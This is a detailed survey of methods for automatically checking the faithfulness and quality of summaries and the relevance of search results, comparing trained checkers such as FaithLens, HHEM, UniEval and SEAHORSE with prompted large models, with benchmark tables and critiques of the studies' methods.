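Seo and colleagues created training data to address this. Llama 3.1 405B extracts a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and finds the answer in another article. For example, it takes the fact that computers can execute programs from the article on computers, writes a question about what a program is and finds the answer in the article on computer programs. Repeating this gives a chain of facts from different articles, which the model combines into a single claim. To make an unsupported version, the researchers remove some of the articles or change a detail in the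 claim.

One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 57,000 entailment examples from ANLI, and another on the same examples plus 25,200 of the new ones. The additional data raised the score on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0 and on Hover from 75.6 to 81.0. In a more detailed breakdown in the paper's appendix, most of these subset scores are up to three points higher, but the pattern is the same.

The second model, ClearCheck, scored 83.8 on ClearFacts overall, 2.6 points more than MiniCheck. Part of that lead comes from the underlying model. When the researchers trained InternLM2.5 7B, the model behind MiniCheck 7B, on ClearCheck's training data, it scored 82.8 at best.

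ClearCheck can give its verdict directly or write out its reasoning first. Both methods scored 83.8, so the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, although it may help a reader spot a mistake.

### How FaithLens learns to explain its verdicts

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a small checker designed specifically to give useful explanations. The model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that returns a verdict on a claim and a short explanation.

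The training data started with 35,554 public examples, including the synthetic ones that MiniCheck's developers had released. These had labels but no explanations. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, a large general model, reason about each claim, write an explanation and give its own verdict. They then applied three filters:

- **Label correctness.** They discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict differed from the label. This removed 14,258 examples, or 40%. It removes wrong labels but also hard cases that DeepSeek got wrong.
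- **Explanation quality.** They measured how probable the untrained Llama model found the correct label, with and without the explanation. If the explanation raised the probability from 0.6 to 0.8, for instance, they kept the example. If it didn't raise the probability, they discarded it. This removed 4,363 examples.
- **Diversity.** They grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They then showed the Llama model a candidate example before each of these ten. They kept the candidate if it made the correct label more probable for at least five of them. This removed 5,004 examples.

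The 11,929 remaining examples served for ordinary fine-tuning. The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. It used 16,714 further examples, many of which need several steps of reasoning. For each one, FaithLens wrote seven responses, and each response earned a reward of

*R* = *R*<sub>verdict</sub> + *R*<sub>explanation</sub> + *R*<sub>format</sub>.

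Each part of the reward is either 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the verdict is correct. The second is 1 if an untrained Llama 3.1 8B reaches the correct verdict when given the document, the claim and the explanation. The third is 1 if the response has the required layout. Training then favours the responses that received higher rewards than others in their group of seven.

The explanation reward needs no human ratings, but it measures whether an explanation leads to the right verdict, not whether its reasons are correct. If an explanation gives false reasons for the correct verdict, the weaker model may still follow it to that verdict, and the explanation earns the reward.

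Tests that removed parts of the method suggest that most parts help. The full model averaged 86.4 across 12 datasets. It averaged 81.2 without the three filters and 82.6 without reinforcement learning. Removing only the explanation reward lowered the average to 85.7, so that reward mainly affected the explanations.

### FaithLens against larger models

The 12 datasets are the 11 in LLM-AggreFact plus Hover. The table gives average macro F1, the standard deviation across the datasets (a lower figure means more even performance) and the cost of checking about 1,200 claims.

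| Model | Average | Standard deviation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 4.6 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 5.9 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 5.1 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 6.5 | $11.40 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 6.0 | $8.80 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | 7.5 | Not given |
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | 6.6 | Not given |
| FactCG | 78.2 | 7.0 | Not given |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 12.0 | Not given |

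FactCG has 435 million parameters and was trained on much of the same data as FaithLens. AlignScore is one of the older checkers that MiniCheck beat in 2024.

Si and colleagues say that they used the corrected labels from the audit by Seo and colleagues. They ran FaithLens, GPT-5.2 and several other models themselves, but copied the scores of models that Seo and colleagues had already tested. The copied scores are closer to the audit's results with the original labels than to those with the corrected labels. On Hover, for example, *FaithLens* lists o1 at 79.9, while the audit reports 79.5 with the original labels and 84.6 with the corrected ones. For GPT-4o, *FaithLens* lists 73.6, while the audit reports 73.2 with the original labels and 78.2 with the corrected ones.

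The table therefore appears to mix two sets of labels, which makes FaithLens look better than it should against the models whose scores were copied. The next table compares the copied averages with averages of the corrected scores that Seo and colleagues published for the same 12 datasets.

| Model | Listed in *FaithLens* | Corrected labels | Corrected labels, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClearCheck | 80.1 | 86.3 | Not tested |
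| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | 85.1 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 83.3 | 88.3 |
| o1 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 90.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.6 | 86.9 | 85.8 |

If FaithLens's own score of 86.4 uses the corrected labels, it leads ClearCheck by about 0.1 points instead of 6.3, and MiniCheck by 1.3 points instead of 5.7. With nine examples, o1, a model from 2024, is almost four points ahead of FaithLens.

The comparison with GPT-5.2 doesn't have this problem, because Si and colleagues ran both models. But the 0.3-point difference is only about four of the roughly 1,260 items, so the two are effectively tied. On the four summary datasets alone, FaithLens averages 84 and GPT-5.2 81, while DeepSeek-V3.2 is slightly ahead of both. Few-shot prompting might have raised GPT-5.2's score, as it did for most of the models in the audit.

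GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so this result is weak evidence about general models released in 2026. The November 2026 leaderboard described in the previous section includes newer systems, but its top six averages are within two points of each other. Such small differences are hard to interpret because correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items raised the scores of the ranked models in the audit by about 8 to 13 points.

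Small checkers have a much clearer advantage in cost. FaithLens cost about 150 times less than GPT-5.2 and 12 times less than DeepSeek-V3.2, assuming FaithLens ran on a graphics processor rented at $0.80 an hour. It generates its reasoning and an explanation before the verdict, so it is slower than a checker of the same size that returns only a label.

Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4 out of 100, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2, 84.1 for GPT-4o and 77.3 for ClearCheck's written reasoning. Three students also compared FaithLens with GPT-4o on 120 items. They found FaithLens more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but preferred GPT-4o slightly more often for readability.

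GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts. An editor would also see explanations of wrong verdicts, and a fluent one could make the mistake harder to notice.

### HHEM and FaithJudge

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has used both a trained checker and a prompted judge. Since 2023 it has run a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported information. The trained checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores the summaries. Vectara argues in *HHEM 2.1* that prompted judges are slow and expensive, and that using one language model to judge another risks an "echo chamber".

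Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at Vectara, then tested HHEM against other methods in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. One of their test sets was FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each summarised by ten different language models. Its developers had chosen articles on which automatic checkers often disagreed. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries, both on FaithBench alone and averaged across FaithBench and three easier datasets. The zero-shot results all use the same prompt.

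| Method | FaithBench | Four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 (110 million parameters) | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, zero-shot | 53.4% | 65.7% |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o with FaithJudge | 79.5% | Not tested |
| o3-mini with FaithJudge | 84.0% | Not tested |

HHEM was barely better than chance on FaithBench, partly because the articles were chosen using disagreements among a set of checkers that included HHEM. It did better, at 66.7%, when the researchers split the summaries into separate claims. MiniCheck had no part in the selection and still did badly, but on average it clearly beat a general model of its own size.

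Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a form of few-shot prompting. The judge receives the article, the summary to be checked and other summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked each unsupported passage and noted how serious it is. With nine annotated summaries in the prompt, o3-mini caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and passed 176 of 203 faithful ones. The test left out summaries that the annotators found harmless or questionable.

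FaithJudge also ranked the ten summarising models more accurately than the HHEM leaderboard did. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotations, while the HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 differently. If there are no ties, these figures correspond to a Kendall's tau of about 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the HHEM leaderboard.

FaithJudge, however, needs human annotations for every article it covers. It therefore suits a benchmark that reuses the same articles for each new model, but it can't check summaries of unannotated documents. Vectara has kept HHEM for its main leaderboard and runs the FaithJudge leaderboard alongside it. When Vectara replaced the main leaderboard's old articles with a set of more than 7,700, some up to 32,000 tokens long, it continued to score the summaries with a commercial version of HHEM.

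### Disagreement about what counts as an error

Even with detailed examples, the right verdict can be debatable. In one case presented by Tamber and colleagues, a news report says that a chemical plant in China "was slated for" the city of Xiamen until protests led the government to relocate it. The summary says the plant was relocated from Xiamen, which FaithJudge counted as an error because the plant had only been planned for the city.

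Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, annotated another summary of the same report. This summary also said that the plant was relocated from Xiamen, and they did not object to that wording. They classed the sentence as ambiguous because "in 2007" could refer to either the protests or the relocation.

The VeriGray dataset has 2,044 summary sentences, with separate labels for unclear cases. The largest unclear group, about 9% of the sentences, can be verified only with outside knowledge. For example, one document says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. The summary follows from the document only if the reader knows that the Masters winner receives a green jacket.

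Ding and colleagues removed the unclear sentences and tested several checkers on the rest. MiniCheck 7B had a balanced accuracy of 60.8% and caught 26% of the unfaithful sentences. GPT-5, given detailed label definitions but no examples, had a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and caught 71%. So MiniCheck's weak results on hard summaries aren't due only to ambiguous labels.

The size of the gap is less certain, because the documents come from FaithBench and are therefore unusually difficult. Ding and colleagues also used GPT-5 as one of five models that flagged possible labelling errors for review, which may have brought the final labels closer to GPT-5's judgments.

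### Hotel descriptions, an unfamiliar kind of text

Most of the evidence so far comes from news, meetings and Wikipedia. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) studied a commercial use at trivago, a hotel search company, where a language model writes one-sentence highlights from hotel descriptions, such as a mention of a nearby shopping centre. The highlights are meant to sound positive, so a phrase like "a local gem" doesn't count as an error even if the description contains nothing similar.

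In the first part of the study, about 20 people judged each of 120 highlights. The researchers compared automatic scores with the share of people who found unsupported information in each one. The table gives the strength of each rank correlation (Spearman's rho).

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a newer entailment model | 0.67 |
| Share of words that also appear in the description | 0.63 |
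| BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning | 0.57 |
| DeBERTa, an older entailment model | 0.08 |

The best trained model was thus only slightly better than counting shared words, and with 120 highlights the difference could be due to chance. The older entailment model was almost useless because it gave nearly every highlight a score close to 0 or 1. Schmidtová and colleagues' results show that two models trained for the same task can perform very differently on unfamiliar text. They didn't test MiniCheck or HHEM, so the study doesn't show how well a modern faithfulness checker would do.

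Word counting can miss a contradiction between a highlight that says a hotel allows pets and a description that says it doesn't, because the two share most of their words.

In the second part, human annotators and general models marked the exact words that were wrong. GPT-4o marked far more errors than the annotators did, often for nonsensical reasons. o3-mini marked very few, but most of the errors it marked were real. Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that general models are unreliable for this task.

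The human annotations were too poor to support a precise comparison. Only 24% of the paid annotators passed the attention checks, and when trivago's experts reviewed a sample, they found no error in slightly more than half of the marked passages. The two groups of annotators also agreed little about which words were wrong.

### Accuracy, cost and explanation

Small specialised checkers beat general models of similar size. On ClearFacts, MiniCheck 7B scored 81.2, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.2 without examples and 73.9 with them. Small checkers are also competitive with much larger models on the standard benchmarks if the larger models get only instructions, but they fall behind when those models also get good examples. They do much worse on summaries chosen for their difficulty.

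For a few thousand summaries, a large model costs so little that accuracy should usually decide the choice. At the prices in *FaithLens*, checking a million claims would cost about $80 with FaithLens, $1,000 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and nearly $13,000 with GPT-5.2. Worked examples would make the larger models more expensive still, because they lengthen every prompt. A small checker is therefore most useful for continuous monitoring, or for providing rewards when training another model.

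Developers who need explanations can now consider a small model. FaithLens's explanations received higher ratings than GPT-4o's but lower ratings than GPT-5.2's. Explanations add little if a developer only needs a score, since ClearCheck was just as accurate without writing out its reasoning.

Developers can also leave the hard cases to people. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 distinguish sentences the document supports explicitly from those it supports only by implication. GPT-5 could also use web pages the annotators had collected. It labelled more than 60% of the sentences as explicitly supported, and fewer than 4% of these were unfaithful. An editor willing to accept that error rate could review only the remaining sentences.

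## UniEval and SEAHORSE, evaluators of other summary qualities and other languages

A faithfulness checker tests whether the document supports each sentence of a summary. A one-sentence summary of a court case that gave the hearing date but left out the verdict would pass. Detecting the omission requires checking whether the summary covers the document's main points. Checking sentences one at a time also can't show whether they follow on from each other or repeat the same statement, and an ungrammatical sentence can still be fully supported.

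### The SummEval ratings

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, collected human ratings of four separate qualities. They took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and summaries of each article by 16 systems. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on:

- **Coherence:** the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- **Consistency:** the summary is faithful to the article.
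- **Fluency:** each sentence is well formed.
- **Relevance:** the summary includes only the important content of the article.

Summaries can be rated much higher on one of these qualities than on another. NEUSUM, a system that copies sentences from the article, averaged 4.98 for consistency but only 3.22 for coherence.

The experts had all written about summarisation, yet they agreed with each other less in their first scores (alpha 0.41) than the crowd workers did (0.49). They then reconsidered scores that differed by more than two points, which raised their alpha to 0.71. Because they could see each other's earlier scores at this stage, the higher figure overstates how well three experts working independently would agree.

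The average expert and crowd scores had almost no correlation. The crowd workers tended to give a summary similar scores for all four qualities. One summary of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped said the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025) reports that annotators in earlier trials of the four-part scheme also struggled to separate the qualities, and that their agreement was close to zero.

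Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test automatic metrics. Researchers still use SummEval to test prompted judges, for example in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025).

### How UniEval learns from damaged summaries

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built a single model, UniEval, to score all four qualities. They fine-tuned Google's T5-Large to answer a yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is

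score = *P*("yes") / (*P*("yes") + *P*("no")),

where *P* is the probability that the model's answer is that word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.75. For consistency and fluency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results.

In one example, a summary about the footballer Harry Kane jumps from an award nomination to a ceremony and then to an animation. UniEval gave it 0.92 for fluency and 0.04 for coherence. The expert ratings, converted to the same scale, were 1.00 and 0.00.

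Zhong and colleagues had no large set of human ratings to train on, so they treated human-written reference summaries as good examples and damaged them to create bad ones.

| Quality | How they damaged a summary |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Consistency | Changed names or numbers, substituted opposites, or cut part of a sentence |
| Fluency | Repeated, deleted or shuffled a short run of words |
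| Relevance | Replaced several sentences with sentences from similar summaries |

This gave 30,000 examples for each quality, half of them undamaged. Some of the labels are wrong, because deleting an unimportant phrase may leave a sentence fluent. The reference summaries aren't always good either. SummEval's experts gave those from CNN and the Daily Mail only 3.26 for coherence, partly because many are bullet points run together.

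The methods for coherence and relevance are also nearly the same, so the model has little chance to learn the difference between the two qualities. When Zhong and colleagues trained a separate evaluator for each, the relevance evaluator predicted human coherence ratings about as well as the coherence evaluator did (correlations of 0.543 and 0.546).

The model was first trained on about 186,000 yes-or-no items from related tasks, including entailment and recognising the opening sentence of a news article. It was then trained on the four qualities one after another, with a few examples from earlier qualities mixed in to preserve what it had learned. Its average correlation with SummEval's ratings was 0.474, compared with 0.422 without the related tasks and 0.443 when it was trained on all four qualities at once.

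UniEval can also answer some questions it wasn't trained on. Zhong and colleagues asked a version trained on chatbot replies whether a reply was understandable. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.468, compared with 0.327 for the best earlier metric. However, its training had covered naturalness and coherence, which are closely related to understandability.

### UniEval beside G-Eval

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, tested a prompted alternative on the same ratings. Their prompt defines one quality, and the model first writes its own list of evaluation steps. It then reads the article and summary and gives a score from 1 to 5. Models tend to choose the same whole number for many summaries, so G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability:

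score = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 5 × *p*(5).

These probabilities weren't available from GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 answers and used the frequency of each rating instead. If 12 answers were 3 and 8 were 4, the final score would be the average, 3.4.

The table gives rank correlations (Spearman's rho) with SummEval's ratings for individual summaries. The last column is the mean of the other four. Liu and colleagues list an average of 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4, but this doesn't match the mean of their figures for the four qualities.

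| Evaluator | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (word overlap) | 0.167 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.192 |
| UniEval, trained only on consistency | 0.176 | 0.472 | 0.366 | 0.176 | 0.298 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.536 |

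The second row shows that a faithfulness checker is a poor measure of coherence and relevance. UniEval beat GPT-3.5 on every quality and nearly matched GPT-4 on coherence, but was well behind GPT-4 on relevance, the quality for which its training examples were least distinctive.

SummEval's summaries come from systems released between 2017 and 2019, so these results are weak evidence about how either evaluator would handle the more polished summaries of current models. In a separate test, G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human-written summary, though the judges agreed very little with one another (alpha 0.07). *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found a related bias on SummEval, where GPT-4 favoured summaries with predictable wording more than the experts did.

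### SEAHORSE, six questions in six languages

Google researchers collected human ratings for training, a more expensive approach. *SEAHORSE* (2023) contains ratings of 96,645 summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. The source texts are news articles and how-to guides, and the summaries come from eight models and from the original human writers.

The raters were full-time annotators who had practised on summaries with agreed answers. They answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to six questions. They saw only the summary when answering the first three, which concern the writing, and then saw the article before answering the other three. If a summary was incomprehensible, they skipped the remaining questions.

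The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, for each question. The table compares agreement among the raters with the evaluators' performance on held-out summaries. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" summary gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" summary, so 0.5 is chance.

| Question | Raters' agreement | Raters' alpha | Evaluator's correlation | Evaluator's AUC |
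|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it comprehensible? | 93% | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Is it free of needless repetition? | 97% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Is it grammatical? | 89% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Does the article support all of it? | 73% | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Does it capture the main ideas? | 68% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Is it concise? | 72% | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Repetition was the easiest question for both people and models. Which question was hardest depends on the measure. Grammar had the lowest alpha and the lowest correlation, although raters gave the same answer 89% of the time. Most summaries were grammatical, so two raters would often agree by chance, and alpha corrects for this. Main ideas had the lowest raw agreement and the lowest AUC.

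The evaluators' correlations are mostly higher than the raters' alphas, but this doesn't mean the evaluators judge better than people. The correlation compares a graded score with one rater's answer, while alpha compares different raters' yes-or-no answers.

The conciseness question covers more than length because, under the rating instructions, a summary with unsupported information or without the main ideas wasn't a concise representation of the article. When raters answered "no" to the separate question about either problem, they also answered "no" to conciseness in over 99% of cases. A short summary can therefore get a low conciseness score because it contains an invented fact.

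The ratings also show why developers need more than a faithfulness score. PaLM, a large Google model given one example in its prompt, had the highest share of fully supported summaries (71%), probably because it often copied from the article. Only 57% of its summaries captured the main ideas. A fine-tuned version of PaLM scored slightly lower on support (69%) but much higher on main ideas (71%).

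To test how well the evaluators carry over to new languages, the researchers ran three of them on mFACE, a set of rated news summaries in 45 languages. The SEAHORSE evaluator was most reliable on support, its measure of faithfulness, with a correlation of 0.52 across all the languages, the same as a model trained on mFACE's own ratings. Its correlation was lower than that model's on whether a summary was a good summary of the article (0.40 against 0.47) and on comprehensibility (0.15 against 0.35), although its AUC on comprehensibility was higher (0.70 against 0.61).

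### MSumBench and key facts

Min, Lee and colleagues replaced broad ratings with smaller checks in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025). Their benchmark, MSumBench, has 150 documents in English and Chinese from six domains, with summaries by eight models. GPT-4o extracted key facts from each document, using categories suited to the domain. Three models then checked the facts and removed any that failed a majority vote.

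Completeness is the share of key facts that appear in the summary, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact. If a document has ten key facts and a four-sentence summary covers five of them in three of its sentences, completeness is 50% and conciseness is 75%. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without factual errors.

The three annotators for each item had an average alpha of 0.79 when matching key facts and 0.58 when checking for errors. The first figure is far above the 0.40 for SEAHORSE's main-ideas question, but part of the difference may be artificial, because annotators saw Llama 3.1 70B's answers when matching key facts. Min and colleagues found that in an earlier dataset, where annotators saw a model's verdict on factual errors, 95% of the wrong human labels matched that verdict. To reduce this effect in MSumBench's error checks,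 they showed annotators arguments from both sides, followed by a third model's assessment.

None of the four prompted general models was best on everything. On English summaries, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.74 for completeness, 0.61 for faithfulness and 0.60 for conciseness. Completeness was probably easier because the key-fact list already identified the important information. All four models did worse on faithfulness in Chinese than in English. The annotators had judged English translations of the Chinese summaries, so translation errors may account for some of the drop.

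Min and colleagues also tested specialised evaluators, but only for faithfulness and only in English. The table gives correlations with human scores for the faithfulness checkers AlignScore and MiniCheck, and for G-Eval with GPT-4o.

| Evaluator | News | Medical papers | Reports | Bookings | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
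| MiniCheck | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| G-Eval | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Both specialised checkers did well on medical papers and badly on conversations about booking a hotel or a train, so a developer can't assume that a good result on news applies to dialogue.

Their ranking against prompted judges is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Min and colleagues report that G-Eval's correlation on bookings averages 0.75 across GPT-4o and Claude. If GPT-4o scored 0.37, Claude would have to score above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Min and colleagues also tested FineSurE, a 2024 prompting method that asks a model to check each sentence for specific types of error and to match key facts. The table above omits it because its six values in this comparison are identical to its Chinese results elsewhere in the paper, in a different order.

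### Multilingual evaluators without new human labels

Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators*, trained checkers on data that the models produced themselves. Their method starts with how-to guides from wikiHow and repeats four steps:

1. A general model summarises a guide. The researchers label these sentences faithful.
2. The model writes a new guide that contradicts the original, then summarises that. The researchers label these sentences unfaithful to the original. If the original says to soak beans overnight, for instance, the new summary might say to cook them dry.
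3. The model judges each sentence against the original guide and explains its verdict. The researchers keep the judgment if the verdict matches the label, and otherwise allow up to two more attempts.
4. They fine-tune the model on the judgments they kept, using LoRA adapters, and use the improved model as the judge in the next round.

Contradicting the whole guide worked better than inserting errors directly into summary sentences. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the first method raised average balanced accuracy by 10.6 points and the second by 7.2. The second method gained less because the small model often failed to insert a suitable error.

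The next table shows balanced accuracy (in per cent) after training only on English guides, averaged over three runs. The overall average includes tests not listed. The Italian test and one of the two English tests use news summaries from the FRANK dataset, machine-translated for the Italian test. The Arabic test also uses news summaries, and the others use answers to questions based on Wikipedia.

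| Test | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after | Gemma 9B before | Gemma 9B after | MiniCheck 7B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English answers | 69.6 | 76.4 | 76.3 | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.6 |
| French | 63.5 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 75.6 |
| German | 57.9 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 66.3 | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| Hindi | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 |
| Spanish | 61.6 | 75.2 | 73.8 | 77.6 | 73.2 | 81.0 |
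| Arabic | 64.2 | 73.5 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Italian | 68.4 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 | 81.6 | 85.6 |
| English summaries | 75.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 84.6 | 87.5 |
| Average | 65.1 | 75.7 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 80.0 |

Training on English clearly helped in other languages, since Qwen 7B improved in every language. Gemma started out stronger and gained only about two points on average, and its scores fell in German and Arabic. Alfano and colleagues emphasise their best runs, in which both trained models beat MiniCheck on average, but over three runs only Gemma did. MiniCheck, fine-tuned only on English, still scored above 70% in every language except French.

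Across five starting models, training on English alone raised balanced accuracy by 7.8 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a mix of seven languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. Including the test language in the training data tended to help only if the starting model already scored above 65% on a general-knowledge exam in that language, and tended to hurt otherwise, though both effects were weak. Translating the test items into English before judging them usually lowered accuracy, but it helped all four models tested in Hindi, their weakest language.

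Alfano and colleagues also replaced half of the synthetic labels with human ones from FRANK, translated into most of the training languages. Qwen 7B's gain fell from 10 points to 8. The replacement also changed the texts from how-to guides to news, so the smaller gain doesn't show that human labels are worse in general.

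## Pinterest and ARES, relevance models used to measure search quality

Search companies test most changes to their ranking with A/B experiments, which show a control group of users the current version and a treatment group the new one. Clicks are easy to count, but they depend on a result's position and presentation as well as its relevance. A change that tailors results to each user's past interests can raise clicks while pushing irrelevant results to the top of the page. To detect this, a search team needs relevance judgments on the results each group saw. At the image-search company Pinterest, human labels cost about $0.10 each, and a batch of tens of thousands took two days.

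### Fine-tuning against few-shot prompting

Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models*, tested whether small open models could replace human assessors. Their method, QPP-GenRE, estimates how well a search engine has answered a query. A model labels each top result as relevant or irrelevant, and the method computes a standard quality score from those labels.

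They trained LoRA adapters for three models on human labels for 6,980 web search queries, and compared the adapted models with the same models given two worked examples in the prompt. The table shows agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, with the assessors of the 2019 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), part of a long-running series of search evaluations.

| Model | Two examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
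| LLaMA 7B | −0.001 | 0.258 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.018 | 0.381 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.315 | 0.397 |

Fine-tuning helped every model in all four years tested, but it added much less to the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The other two models barely responded to the prompt, so part of their gain may come from learning to do the task at all. All three fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.26 on the 2021 data, but none reached 0.1 on the 2022 data. The 2022 scores may be low partly because the assessors that year judged only one passage from each group of near-duplicates.

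Judging results one at a time also worked better than asking for a score for the whole list. When LLaMA 7B labelled each result, the estimated scores correlated with the true ones at 0.54 on the 2019 data. The correlation was 0.17 when Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues trained the model to give the list's score directly.

### How Pinterest grades a result

Pinterest's evaluator also judges results one at a time. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (Wang, Whitworth and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company uses it in A/B experiments. Each search result is a Pin, which is an image or video with a title, a description and often a link. The table shows the five relevance grades, with invented examples for the query "blue velvet sofa".

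| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, highly relevant | Matches the query exactly | A blue velvet sofa |
| 4, relevant | A close match or possible substitute | A blue linen sofa |
| 3, marginally relevant | Related, but matches only in part | Cushions for a velvet sofa |
| 2, irrelevant | Same general category, wrong purpose | A wooden dining table |
| 1, highly irrelevant | Nothing to do with the query | A cake recipe |

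The researchers fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual model, on about 2.6 million human-labelled query–Pin pairs. It is a cross-encoder, so it reads the query and the Pin's text together and can relate words in one to words in the other. A bi-encoder is faster but misses some of these connections, because it turns each text into a list of numbers separately and then compares the lists. The final layer scores each of the five grades, and the evaluator returns the highest-scoring one.

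The model receives an automatic caption in place of the image, along with the Pin's title and description, the linked page's title and description, the names of the boards where users have saved the Pin, and past queries that led many users to it. In earlier experiments with another base model, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Pinterest Search Relevance Using Large Language Models*, found that captions alone gave 45.7% accuracy. Adding the Pin's own title and description raised this to 56.1%, and adding the remaining text raised it to 58.0%.

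The much larger Llama 3 8B was slightly more accurate than XLM-RoBERTa in those experiments (60.2% against 58.8%), but it took six times as long to run and cost six times as much. Pinterest chose XLM-RoBERTa, which labels 150,000 pairs in half an hour on one graphics processor.

### From grades to a page score

Pinterest combines the grades of the top 25 results into a score called sDCG@25. For the top *K* results, with *l*<sub>k</sub> as the grade of the result in position *k*, the formula is

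sDCG@*K* = Σ [*l*<sub>k</sub> / log₂(1 + *k*)] / Σ [5 / log₂(1 + *k*)],

where both sums run from *k* = 1 to *K*. The logarithm gives lower positions less weight. For a page of three results, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5. Grades of 5, 4 and 2, in that order, give 8.52 out of a possible 10.65, or 0.80. The same results in reverse order score only 0.66.

sDCG compares the page with one made up entirely of grade-5 results, whereas the more common measure, nDCG, compares it with the best possible ordering of the documents that exist. A query for which Pinterest has no good Pins therefore gets a low sDCG score however well the engine orders the results. The lowest possible score is 0.2, because the lowest grade is 1.

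### Agreement with human labels

The evaluator gave the same grade as the human annotators for 73.7% of pairs and was within one grade for 91.7%. Wang, Xu and colleagues estimate that a single human rater is only about 70% accurate.

The next table compares page scores based on the evaluator's grades with those based on human grades. Each error is the evaluator's score minus the human score, and the last column leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of errors.

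| Market | Kendall's tau | Mean error | Middle 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.652 | 0.005 | −0.047 to 0.059 |
| France | 0.483 | 0.021 | −0.022 to 0.079 |
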